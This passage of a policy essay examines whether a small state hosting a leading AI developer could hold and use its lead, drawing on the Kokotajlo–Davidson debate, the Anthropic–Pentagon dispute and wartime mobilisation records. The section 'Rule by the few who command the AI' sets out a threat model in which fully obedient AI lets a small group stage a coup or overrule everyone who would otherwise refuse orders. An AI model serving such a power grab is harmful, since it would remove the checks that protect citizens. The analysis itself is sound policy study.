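His main reply was that the copiers would have AI too. If AI makes inventing a hundred times faster, it should make copying at least that much faster, since a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo then realised that they had been imagining different scenarios, as he had pictured superintelligence on one side and human engineers on the other. He accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil had AI workers as good as the leader's, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

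The argument then depended on how good the followers' AI would be. Kokotajlo took his figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in 2025. When the leader in that scenario does research at a hundred times human speed, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson granted that German companies using Chinese AI might well be too slow under those conditions. He compared the leader's advantage to having a thousand times as many researchers, who were also much smarter and thought four times faster.

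But Davidson expected the rapid software progress to run out eventually, and followers would soon afterwards have AI nearly as good as the leader's. If building the new factories and robots still took many years, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thought the intelligence explosion and the industrial explosion would overlap, so the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful output by the time the followers' AI was good enough. For that to happen, the leader would have to finish much of the construction during a six-month lead.

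Selling AI products also reveals information that helps rivals catch up. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of how performance rose with the computing spent on each answer. Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that even this graph made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also use a model's answers to train their own, and no seller can stop a foreign buyer from taking a robot apart to see how it works.

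Davidson thinks a leader that refused to sell would give up a great deal of money. Superintelligence would supply vast amounts of thinking, which is worth most when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are outside any one country. In his example, American AI systems tell German workers how to make advanced robots with the machines they already have. American companies might take much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

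Keeping its AI at home would be a bigger problem for a small state than for the United States. About 99% of the world's economy lies outside Israel, so an Israeli developer that did this would have very few factories to work with. Kokotajlo proposed that the developer keep its best AI and physical technology and sell the second best. It could also sell drugs, films and games, as Israel does in his scenario. Selling a drug reveals much less about the AI that designed it than selling access to the model would. His plan works if these safer products bring in enough money to pay for the imports.

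A small state with only one AI developer has one advantage in preventing copying, because it has no other companies to restrain. Davidson doubted that the United States could prevent copying, since its AI companies would compete to sell abroad and the government would have to stop them all. If the small state's developer and government wanted the same thing, they would come closer than the United States does to the single coordinated actor that Davidson thought necessary.

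### The gaps measured in 2026

So far, followers have stayed close. Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public models in December 2026. That October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag about twice as long in cybersecurity. Both can be right, because a model can do well on general tests and worse in one difficult field. A year earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had described a similar spread, with a lag of three months in certain abilities and more than six months for open models in general. A state that wanted its lead for military purposes should care more about the lag in difficult fields than about the average.

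China's developers have kept this close with roughly a seventh of America's compute, partly by copying. DeepSeek built its R1 model by adopting and improving training techniques from American companies, as Forethought notes. China's progress suggests that a small state could get near the frontier without most of the world's chips. It also suggests that even a leader with far more chips than its rival cannot easily pull away, and a small state would be trying to do so with fewer.

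A six-month lead in AI now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. The evaluation group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a developer six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long, or roughly eight and a half hours.

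Task length may be a poor guide to research output per chip, but if the leader's workers were only about three times as productive, rather than a hundred times, the follower in the worked example would catch up in two months even with a weak bottleneck. On this evidence, a small state that took the lead today could expect to hold it for months at most. The measurements can't settle what would happen later, because no developer is yet known to be doing research at close to a hundred times human speed. Kokotajlo's argument is about that later period, when a three-month lag could have very different consequences.

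The public gap may also be shorter than the real one, because developers use new models internally before they release them and keep some, like Mythos 5, from most customers. If a developer works with a model for four months before the public sees it, a rival that appears to be three months behind is really seven months behind. If the rival also holds its model back for a month before release, the real gap is six months.

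Governments could lengthen the gap further. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, which would leave countries that rely on downloads further behind. Withholding the weights would not slow a rival developer that trained its own models.

A small state could try to protect its lead by keeping its best model secret. Rivals could not then query the model, copy its answers or learn from the announcement that it existed. But the state would also give up the large income it could earn by selling access, when it needed to pay for chips, materials and machines from abroad.

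## Joining the state and the developer

A state does not automatically gain much from hosting the leading developer. A developer free to trade sells to whoever pays most, and if the host has 1% of the world economy, nearly all of those buyers are abroad. Davidson therefore asked Kokotajlo whether the developer and the Israeli government would merge.

Davidson also pointed out that robots built in Germany count as German output even when an Israeli or American company designed them, and the German government can tax them. The state hosting the developer taxes the company's profits and its employees' wages. Ireland collected about €28 billion in corporation tax in 2024, excluding back taxes from Apple, mostly from foreign multinationals. But the Irish government has no say in what Apple designs. A frontier developer might also pay less tax than Apple does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth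 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue reached $17 billion.

After a merger, or *fusion*, the state and the developer could keep their best models in the country and refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up. They could also spend any income the developer had left after paying for its chips on a single national programme.

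Davidson argued that a developer that designs its own robots has good reason to stop foreigners from using its AI to copy them, but one that only sells access to its AI does not. If an Israeli manufacturer uses the AI to invent a robot, the developer can earn a second fee from a German manufacturer that uses the same AI to copy it. Only the government would want to block the second sale, so fusion matters most when companies other than the developer own the inventions.

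Kokotajlo replied that the company might manage without the state by building its own robot economy. Davidson's essay for Forethought gives him some support, because a company is easier to coordinate than a country and less likely to make trades that spread its technology. But Davidson also says the company would have to lobby hard against its own government, which would have strong security reasons to step in.

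Kokotajlo also expected cash to become almost worthless once the robot economy was large enough. If so, the host's tax revenue would be almost worthless too. A government that wanted lasting power from the company would need a claim on the machines, or a say in the company's decisions, well before then.

### Contracts, vetoes, orders and ownership

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways for the United States to create a national AI project. The government could nationalise developers, build its own project or form a partnership with private companies. A small state is unlikely to have enough researchers for a separate project, so it would have to nationalise or partner with the developer it already has.

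A procurement contract is the weakest way to join a state and a developer. Under Israel's Nimbus contract of 2021, worth about $1.2 billion, Google and Amazon provide cloud services from data centres in Israel. Israeli officials said the terms bar the two companies from cutting off particular government bodies. Microsoft, which works for Israel under other agreements, cut off some services to a defence ministry unit in September 2025, after press reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Even under a contract as strict as Nimbus, the supplier can still sell the same product to everyone else. To buy exclusive use of a leading developer's models, a state would have to replace all the revenue the developer earns from other customers.

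A *golden share* is a small shareholding that gives the state a veto over certain decisions. When the shipping company ZIM listed in New York in 2021, Israel held a share of this kind. It required ZIM to keep its headquarters in Israel, have an Israeli chief executive and a mostly Israeli board, and maintain a fleet of at least eleven ships. Anyone buying a large stake also needed the state's consent. A similar share in an AI developer could block a foreign takeover or a move abroad, and a carefully written one might block the export of weights. It would be much less useful for mobilisation, because a veto can't compel the developer to take on new work such as designing robot factories.

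Emergency production laws let a government require companies to act. Under Switzerland's National Economic Supply Act of 2016, the Federal Council can order changes in production, require deliveries and restrict exports during a severe shortage of vital goods or services. The Swiss wrote the law for goods such as fuel, food and medicine, and a government would struggle to describe an AI lead as a shortage. The American Defense Production Act is broader. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use it to claim so much of the country's computing resources that no private company could carry out a frontier training run, with much the same result as nationalisation. A small state could pass a similar law, but the law would apply only to chips on its own territory.

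Nationalisation gives the state full legal control of a company's assets within its borders. In October 2008 Iceland passed an emergency law and within days took over its three largest banks, whose combined assets were about ten times the country's annual output. The domestic branches kept working, but Britain used an anti-terrorism law to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, one of the three. A state that nationalised a developer with rented chips in Texas should expect a similar response from the United States.

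*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments will seek control over the strategic uses of AI without owning the technology itself. Such control might be enough for the United States, which mainly wants its armed forces to have good models and its rivals to go without. The small state in the Israel scenario needs more, because it has to decide what the researchers work on, who may buy the results and where the money goes. No combination of contracts and vetoes would easily give it control over all three.

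### A company larger than its host

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion in revenue a year. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its last private funding round (The Next Web, *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*). As it prepared to list its shares in November, media reports gave a target valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). OpenAI's last valuation was similar to Anthropic's, at $852 billion (Fortune, 2026).

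The table sets Anthropic's revenue and the low end of that target against rounded figures for three small states.

| State | Annual output | Central government budget | Anthropic's revenue as a share of output | Anthropic's revenue as a share of the budget | $1.5 trillion valuation compared with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | $600 billion | $200 billion | 11% | 34% | 2.5 times |
| Singapore | $600 billion | $100 billion | 11% | 68% | 2.5 times |
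| Switzerland | $1 trillion | $110 billion | 7% | 62% | 1.5 times |

Switzerland's federal budget leaves out the cantons and communes, which together spend more than the federal government does.

The revenue shares overstate how much of the economy such a company would make up. National output counts only the value a company adds to what it buys, and a frontier developer buys a lot of computing. If Anthropic were Israeli and spent half its revenue on chips rented abroad, it would add at most $34 billion, or a little under 6% of Israel's output. But its revenue has grown fast. Quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, and two more doublings would take annual revenue above Israel's whole budget.

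No small state could easily buy control at these prices. Half of a $1.5 trillion company costs $750 billion, which is more than Israel produces in a year and over a third of Norway's sovereign fund. The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026) reported that investors' expectations of the company's value had slipped from $2 trillion in August to between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion in October. Even at a lower price, an owner would also inherit the company's obligations, and The Straits Times put Anthropic's spending commitments at nearly $900 billion. Iceland avoided a similar burden in 2008 by moving its banks' domestic business into new banks and leaving the foreign debts with the old ones, whose creditors bore the losses. A state that likewise left a developer's commitments unpaid would probably lose the developer's rented chips and any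 hope of buying more.

Small countries have hosted very large companies before. At its peak around 2000, the phone maker Nokia produced about 4% of Finland's output and about a fifth of its exports. Taiwan, whose economy is a little under 1% of the world's, depends even more on the chip manufacturer TSMC, which by common estimates produces about 8% of Taiwan's output. In 2023 the market value of the drug maker Novo Nordisk passed Denmark's annual output. All three states kept control of their own laws, so a company can be worth more than its host's annual output without taking over the government.

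Nokia had political influence in Finland. In 2009 the Finnish parliament passed a law, known as Lex Nokia, that let employers examine records of employees' emails when they suspected leaks of company secrets. The newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* had reported that Nokia threatened to leave Finland if the law failed, which Nokia denied. Finland had no way to save Nokia's phone business once Apple and Google had overtaken it, and Microsoft bought what was left in 2014.

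TSMC is closer to fusion. The Taiwanese government put up nearly half of its starting capital in 1987 and still owns about 6%. It also restricts what TSMC may make abroad, aiming to keep the company's foreign plants about two generations behind those in Taiwan. TSMC sells its best chips worldwide but keeps its most advanced manufacturing process in Taiwan, which is roughly what Kokotajlo proposed for his AI company. This works for TSMC partly because customers can't learn to make a chip by using one, whereas they can learn a good deal about an AI model by asking it questions.

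Bargaining between a small state and a leading AI developer would probably be more one-sided than in Finland or Taiwan. The government would need the developer's models to run its factories and weapons, and perhaps also to check whether the developer was keeping its promises. According to Davidson's essay, a company could protect a monopoly by making the government over-reliant on its services. But the state has courts and police, and controls the electricity supply. This leverage is greatest at the beginning, while the company still needs land, power and permits, so a government that wanted a veto should ask for it then.

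### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest example of a dispute between a state and a developer comes from the United States. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and allow "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records that Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

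Both sides' reasons would also apply in a small state. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had never anticipated. The Pentagon held that an elected government, not a private supplier, decides how the armed forces fight. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February 2026 that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department.

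Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give in. Otherwise he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The company received notice of the formal designation on 4 March. That same day, a senior Pentagon official emailed its chief executive about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

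Two courts then reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred enforcement of the measures. But Hegseth had also designated the company under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation.

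The ruling was still in force in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

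The judges disagreed partly about how much power a developer keeps after it hands over a model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the three appeal judges stressed AI's unpredictability at the hearing in May, and that one called it "a fundamental black box". The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Lin, after reviewing the technical evidence, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the Pentagon asked the model.

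A government that holds its own copy of the weights can go on using them after a quarrel with the company, but it still needs the company to train the next model. Losing access to new models would be a mild inconvenience in ordinary times. During an intelligence explosion it would be close to losing the lead, because a six-month-old copy might be nearly useless against a rival's newest system.

The Pentagon also had far more leverage than a small state would. Its spending mattered little to Anthropic, since $100 million a year is about 0.15% of the company's current revenue. The designation and the ban on contractors hurt Anthropic much more, and the company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Few small states have enough military contractors to make such a threat. The Pentagon could also turn to other American developers, and Anthropic had offered to help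 it switch. In a country with one developer, the state and the developer would have to settle their dispute or give up the project.

Developers and governments can still work together. Anthropic had accepted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and government agencies were discussing its Mythos model with it within weeks of the ban. A company founded in Israel by Israelis might agree with its government about far more. But the dispute does show that a government can turn against terms it has already been working under. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always contained the two restrictions, and the Pentagon had not treated them as a security risk until it decided that no supplier should set such limits.

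### Rule by the few who command the AI

Full fusion would rule out such a dispute, and so remove one of the few outside limits on how a government uses its AI. Davidson described the danger to Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Leaders today depend on thousands of soldiers and officials who can refuse an illegal order or carry it out very slowly. Developers could build AI systems that obey completely, which might let one person command a workforce, and eventually an army, without objection. Davidson thinks this person could be a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company.

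People in small states have constrained their governments by refusing to work or serve. In March 2023 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, suspended a plan to weaken the courts after mass protests, a general strike and warnings from reservists that they would stop reporting for duty. An automated civil service and a fleet of drones would have kept operating through the strike.

Money could weaken the public's position as well. A government funded by taxes has to keep its taxpayers working and reasonably content. If one company's income covered most of the budget, the government would need them less. This has happened in many oil states, though not in Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil. The comparison suggests that a country's institutions before the money arrives matter a great deal, and a state with a six-month lead would have no time to improve them.

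Joining the state and the developer also makes a coup more attractive. If a government puts the models, the sales and the income under one authority, anyone who seizes that authority controls all three. Davidson's essay describes a coup as one way a country could become coordinated enough to block profitable foreign sales, because a small group with obedient AI could overrule everyone who wanted to trade. In a small state, a few hundred people might have access to the best models, and many would know one another.

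One safeguard is to give several institutions control over the AI, so that parliament or the courts could stop an order from the executive. Davidson's minimum requirement is that AI replacing officials must not obey every instruction. But someone has to list the orders it should refuse, and Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on two items. Public consent is even harder to arrange. An open vote on joining the state and the developer would reveal the state's plans to every foreign government, while a secret programme would commit citizens to a dangerous project they had no chance to reject.

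### Whether investors and staff would stay

Investors can tolerate state control when they know about it in advance and it lets them keep the profits. ZIM's shareholders bought into a company with a golden share, and foreigners own most of TSMC despite Taiwan's restrictions. Fusion would be much harder for them to accept, because refusing foreign sales means giving up most of the developer's income. Existing shareholders could not take their money back, but they could sell their shares for whatever anyone would pay and sue for compensation in foreign courts. They would also stop providing new capital, so the state would have to pay for the next generation of chips itself.

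Staff can leave more quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had full legal authority over the company, but it reinstated him within five days. Employees of frontier developers also hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, so a ban on foreign sales would reduce that wealth.

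Some employees would object on principle. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor, in the appeal over the Pentagon's designation. Others might be forced to stop work. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for Americans who help China make advanced chips, and many American engineers and executives at Chinese chip companies stopped work within days. A similar rule could remove the American staff of a developer joined to the state just as quickly, and a country of ten million people would have trouble replacing them.

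A state could offer researchers citizenship, very high pay and a share of the project's earnings. It could also bar people with secret knowledge from leaving, but researchers kept against their will could do poor work without anyone being able to prove it. This problem would shrink as AI took over their work. A developer whose models did nearly all the research could lose most of its staff and continue, so joining the two would be safest late in the intelligence explosion, when the researchers would also have lost most of their power to object.

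## What past wartime mobilisations achieved

A government that controlled a leading developer would still need factories, workers and materials to build whatever the AI designed. Many governments have diverted these from civilian use in wartime, most thoroughly during the Second World War. Their experience gives some idea of how much such a shift can produce and how long it takes.

The result depends on the size of the economy, the share of it that the government redirects, and the time the shift takes. For any period,

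extra military output = annual output × average rise in the military share × length of the period in years

Israel's annual output is $600 billion. If it raised the military's share of that output steadily from 5% to 50% over two years, about as fast as any major power managed in the Second World War, the share would be 11 percentage points higher after six months. The average increase over those six months would be half that, so Israel would gain about $17 billion of extra military output, roughly what the United States spends on defence in a week.

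### Size and organisation in the Second World War

*The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) gives the output of the great powers and the share of national income they spent on the war. The table multiplies the two to estimate war spending in billions of 1990 dollars. The estimates are rough because the definition of national income varies a little between countries.

| Year | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany |
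|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 869 × 1% = 9 | 287 × 15% = 43 | no share given | 384 × 23% = 88 |
| 1940 | 943 × 2% = 19 | 316 × 44% = 139 | 417 × 17% = 71 | 387 × 40% = 155 |
| 1941 | 1,094 × 11% = 120 | 344 × 53% = 182 | 359 × 28% = 101 | 412 × 52% = 214 |
| 1942 | 1,235 × 31% = 383 | 353 × 52% = 184 | 274 × 61% = 167 | 417 × 64% = 267 |
| 1943 | 1,399 × 42% = 588 | 361 × 55% = 199 | 305 × 61% = 186 | 426 × 70% = 298 |
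| 1944 | 1,499 × 42% = 630 | 346 × 53% = 183 | 362 × 53% = 192 | 437 × about 75% = 328 |

Germany made the largest effort of the four until 1941 because it had started first. The United States overtook it in 1942 and was spending about twice as much by 1943, although it gave the war a much smaller share of its income. Harrison points out that Japan and Italy had such small economies that even a high share of their income hardly mattered against Britain and America together. By the same measure, Sweden's entire output in 1938 was $30 billion, or 5% of what the United States spent on the war in 1943.

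Weapons production roughly followed economic size. The main Allied powers together had an economy two to three times as large as that of the Axis powers, and from 1942 to 1944 they built 2.6 times as many combat aircraft and nearly five times as many tanks.

The Soviet Union produced far more weapons than the size of its economy would suggest. In 1942, after the German invasion, its economy was only two-thirds as large as Germany's, and poorer countries under that kind of attack had usually collapsed. But from 1942 to 1944 it built 77,500 tanks to Germany's 35,200, and 84,800 combat aircraft to Germany's 65,000. It had moved 44% of its national income from civilian to military uses in two years, more than any other power. Its factories also made long runs of a few standard designs, while German industry relied on skilled craftsmen and kept improving its products until 1942 or 1943. Part of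 the difference arose because the Soviet Union built very few warships, while Germany built hundreds of submarines.

Italy never spent more than 23% of its national income on the war. Harrison argues that the loss of imports, above all coal and oil, held back both Italy and Japan. Japan reached 76% in 1944, but its economy collapsed soon afterwards. Britain also depended on imported food and fuel, yet it spent more than half of its income on the war for four years. Its ships continued to get through, and it had the transport and administration of a rich country, which made rationing work. Today's rich small states have similar administrative strengths, but they would also need the imports.

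A country can also raise the share of national income it uses for war by drawing on other countries' resources. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) separates the resources each country used in the war from those it supplied itself. Its measure of national income differs slightly from the one in the table. In 1943 the Soviet Union used resources equal to 76% of its national income for war, of which 58 percentage points came from its own economy. Germany used 76% and supplied 60%, and Britain used 57% and supplied 47%. The Soviet Union and Britain got most of the difference from North America, while Germany took it from the countries it had occupied. A small state would have to buy such help or find an ally willing to give it.

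Germany and Japan knew that their opponents had larger economies. They hoped to win quickly with better armies and surprise attacks, and until 1942 this nearly worked. They lost because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States held out long enough to use their larger economies to produce weapons. A small state with an AI lead would likewise be betting that it could finish before larger countries mobilised.

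### How American industry converted

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American companies could build at most 15,000, and they still assembled planes largely by hand. British and French orders had already paid for new factory space. Those orders may have brought the peak of American production forward by a year, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

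Disputes over contract terms caused the first delay. In June 1940 Congress cut the maximum profit on military aircraft from 12% of cost to 8%, and the manufacturers refused to sign. They also wanted to write off new factories against tax in five years instead of sixteen to twenty, because the emergency might end and leave them with plants nobody needed. Seven weeks after Congress provided money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. Congress gave way in October, replacing the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowing the faster write-off.

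Even then, private companies and banks would not take on most of the risk. The government paid 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945, usually by building a factory and leasing it to a manufacturer. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production in the first year of the war relied on older factories that the companies had enlarged.

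New factories were useless without machine tools, the lathes, grinders and milling machines that cut metal parts. Many officials demanding new plants did not realise this, according to the trade magazine American Machinist. In two years the toolmakers raised their workforce from 43,000 to 110,000 and their annual deliveries from $200 million to $840 million, according to Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, though their trade association put 1941 deliveries at $775 million. This was still too little, and the Martin company's bomber plant in Omaha had only half of its machine tools by the date it was supposed to have them all.

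These delays added up. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* pointed out in 1942 that most of the weapons then in use were six months old. They came from plants that had started work in 1941, using machine tools ordered even earlier. By the middle of 1943 the country had more machine tools than it needed, and the main worries were aluminium and skilled workers.

Ford's Willow Run plant near Detroit shows that changing products was hard even for an expert in mass production. Ford first agreed to make parts for 100 B-24 bombers a month, which other companies would assemble. The government soon raised this to 150 sets of parts and 200 complete bombers. Ford found that drawings existed for only about 80% of the aircraft, and that many contradicted one another. Its engineers replaced 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

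Ford started production later than most other aircraft manufacturers and needed more of their help than it had expected. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, visited its Willow Run plant in April 1942 and February 1943. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* says that the company's managers blamed design changes and that Truman was unimpressed. In 1944, however, the plant produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than half of Germany's total that year and the most any American plant produced in any year.

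*The Production Record*, another chapter of the official history, gives the totals. Airframe weight is a better measure of American output than the number of planes, because the planes became much larger.

| Year | American military aircraft | American airframe weight, million pounds | British aircraft | German aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 25 | 15,049 | 10,826 |
| 1941 | 19,433 | 90 | 20,094 | 11,776 |
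| 1942 | 47,836 | 315 | 23,672 | 15,556 |
| 1943 | 85,898 | 759 | 26,263 | 25,527 |
| 1944 | 96,318 | 1,101 | 26,461 | 39,807 |

Aircraft production, measured by weight, grew 45-fold in four years, doubling about every nine months. This is a little faster than the yearly doubling that Binder calculated for a fully automated economy. But the aircraft industry started small and could draw workers, metal and machine tools from an economy hundreds of times its size. A whole country can't grow that way unless it draws resources from other countries.

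The aircraft industry's workforce, including subcontractors, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million at the end of 1943. Assembly lines divided the work into simple tasks that people could learn quickly, but the lines still needed skilled technicians and supervisors. Managers were scarce too. The five largest airframe companies averaged 3,500 employees each in 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. *The Production Record* cites a study that found the time needed to build up management was among the main limits on how fast the industry could expand.

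### How much the plants learned

Workers needed less and less time to build each plane. At Boeing's Seattle plant, a B-17 took 35,400 hours of labour in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. An old industry rule of thumb held that each doubling of the total number built cut the labour per plane by about 20%. By that rule, the 20,000th plane would take less than a quarter of the labour of the 200th, so a country that builds weapons by the hundred would miss most of the gain.

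The rule may exaggerate how much plants learn from experience, because the military gave more orders to plants it already expected to do well. In *Learning by Necessity*, Ilzetzki (2023) tried to separate learning from the military's choice of plants, using monthly reports from 61 wartime plants making 83 models of aircraft. The reports gave the hours of labour in the last plane finished each month, the floor space in use and the number of shifts.

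For each production line, he estimated demand from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of plane, such as fighters or bombers. Orders for fighters rose in 1943, for example, because commanders had learned that bombers needed escorts. The increase didn't depend on any one fighter plant's efficiency, so a later rise in the plant's productivity was more likely to be a result of the orders than their cause. He also allowed for permanent differences between lines and for changes that affected all of them in the same month.

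Ilzetzki found that 1% more demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1% within a year. In symbols,

percentage rise in productivity ≈ ⅓ × percentage rise in demand

If the same relationship held for large changes, doubling a plant's orders would raise its output per hour by about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). He found a similar gain in *total factor productivity*, which measures output against labour and capital together, so extra floor space for workers does not by itself explain the increase.

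Plants that used their buildings and equipment most intensively at the start had 60% larger gains in output per hour than the others, and twice the gains in total factor productivity. These busy plants could not easily add shifts, so they had a stronger reason to change how they worked, which Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity". Managers brought in assembly lines, tried to reduce absenteeism and sent work to other companies. In the half-year after a rise in demand, the busy plants moved about 10% of their hours of work to outside suppliers, while the less busy ones did not increase outside work. The final version of the paper, *Learning by Necessity* (2024), reports the same pattern.

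*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* finds, however, that total factor productivity across American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. Both findings can be true because Ilzetzki compared aircraft production lines with one another. His method does not capture disruption that hit all of those lines equally, or the effects on factories that lost workers and materials to the aircraft industry. A small state that put all its resources into robot factories could likewise get very good at building robots while the rest of its economy became less efficient.

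### Small states under arms

Sweden, Switzerland, Finland and Israel have all mobilised against larger neighbours or coalitions. They put about as large a share of their population under arms as the great powers did, but weapons and fuel were much harder to find at home. The figures below are approximate, and the share of output is especially uncertain for Finland.

| State | People under arms at or near the peak | Share of population | Military share of output | Critical imports |
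|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1940 to 1943 | 300,000 | 5% | a tenth | coal and oil |
| Switzerland, 1939 to 1945 | 430,000 | 10% | a tenth | coal, iron and oil |
| Finland, 1941 to 1944 | 475,000 | 13% | a third | grain, coal and weapons |
| Israel, 1973 to 1975 | 400,000 | 12% | 30% | weapons and credit |

Sweden lost most of its overseas trade in April 1940, when Germany occupied Denmark and Norway. It had bought much of its coal from Britain, and now Germany was almost the only seller. In exchange, Sweden sent Germany 8 to 10 million tonnes of iron ore a year, as well as ball bearings and timber. Until August 1943, it also let German soldiers cross its territory by train to and from Norway, and they made about two million such journeys. A few ships could still reach Gothenburg from overseas, but only with permission from both Germany and Britain. With so little oil coming in, tens of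 thousands of Swedish cars and lorries ran on gas made from wood or charcoal.

Sweden had ordered fighter aircraft from the United States, which blocked many of the deliveries in 1940. Swedish engineers then designed their own fighter, the J 22, using steel and plywood to save aluminium, and Swedish industry copied an American engine for it without a licence. The J 22 first flew in September 1942 and was a good fighter, but Sweden built only 198, fewer than the number of military aircraft American factories produced per day in March 1944.

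In September 1939, Switzerland called up a tenth of its population within days. It could not keep so many people away from farms and factories, and after France fell in June 1940 the army sent most of them home. By then Germany and Italy controlled nearly every route into the country. Germany withheld coal until the Swiss signed a new trade agreement in August.

Switzerland supplied Germany with machine tools, aluminium, precision parts and weapons in exchange for coal and iron, and lent Germany much of the money to buy these goods. By the end of the war Germany owed Switzerland more than a billion francs, close to a tenth of a year's Swiss output. Swiss railways carried German coal through the Alps to Italy, and the Swiss National Bank bought large amounts of German gold, some of it looted from occupied countries. The trade gave Germany a reason to leave Switzerland alone, but it also put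 Swiss factories to work for the country most likely to invade.

Finland fought the Soviet Union alone in the winter of 1939 to 1940 and alongside Germany from 1941. It called up so many men in 1941 that farms and industry ran short of workers, and over the following winter the army had to release more than 100,000 men. Finland depended on Germany for grain, fuel and weapons. When Germany learned in 1944 that the Finns were discussing peace with the Soviet Union, it stopped deliveries.

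A major Soviet attack in June 1944 left Finland desperate for anti-tank weapons. President Risto Ryti got them from Germany by promising in writing that he would not make peace without its consent. He resigned in August, and his successor treated the promise as Ryti's personal commitment and signed an armistice in September. Finland kept its independence but lost about a tenth of its territory.

When Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, Israel called up its reserves in a few days because it had trained and equipped them in advance. The call-up took so many workers that much of the civilian economy nearly stopped. Israel was losing aircraft and using up ammunition faster than it could replace them, and the United States flew in about 22,000 tons of supplies over the following month. Most European allies would not let the American transport planes land, so the airlift relied on a base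 in the Portuguese Azores.

President Nixon also asked Congress for $2.2 billion in emergency aid, roughly a fifth of Israel's annual output. This help gave the United States influence over how the war ended. After Israeli forces surrounded Egypt's Third Army, the United States pressured Israel into letting supplies reach it. Israel's military spending stayed near 30% of output for two more years, and its economy grew slowly for a decade after the war.

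Mobilisation helped these states survive or stay out of war, but it did not let any of them outproduce a great power. The countries that supplied their imports could usually ask for more than money. A small state with an AI lead would have much more valuable things to sell than Swedish ore or Swiss machine tools, but a supplier that felt threatened might not want AI services in return. The small state's bargaining power would be greatest with materials it could stockpile before anyone knew about the lead.

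### What would change with AI

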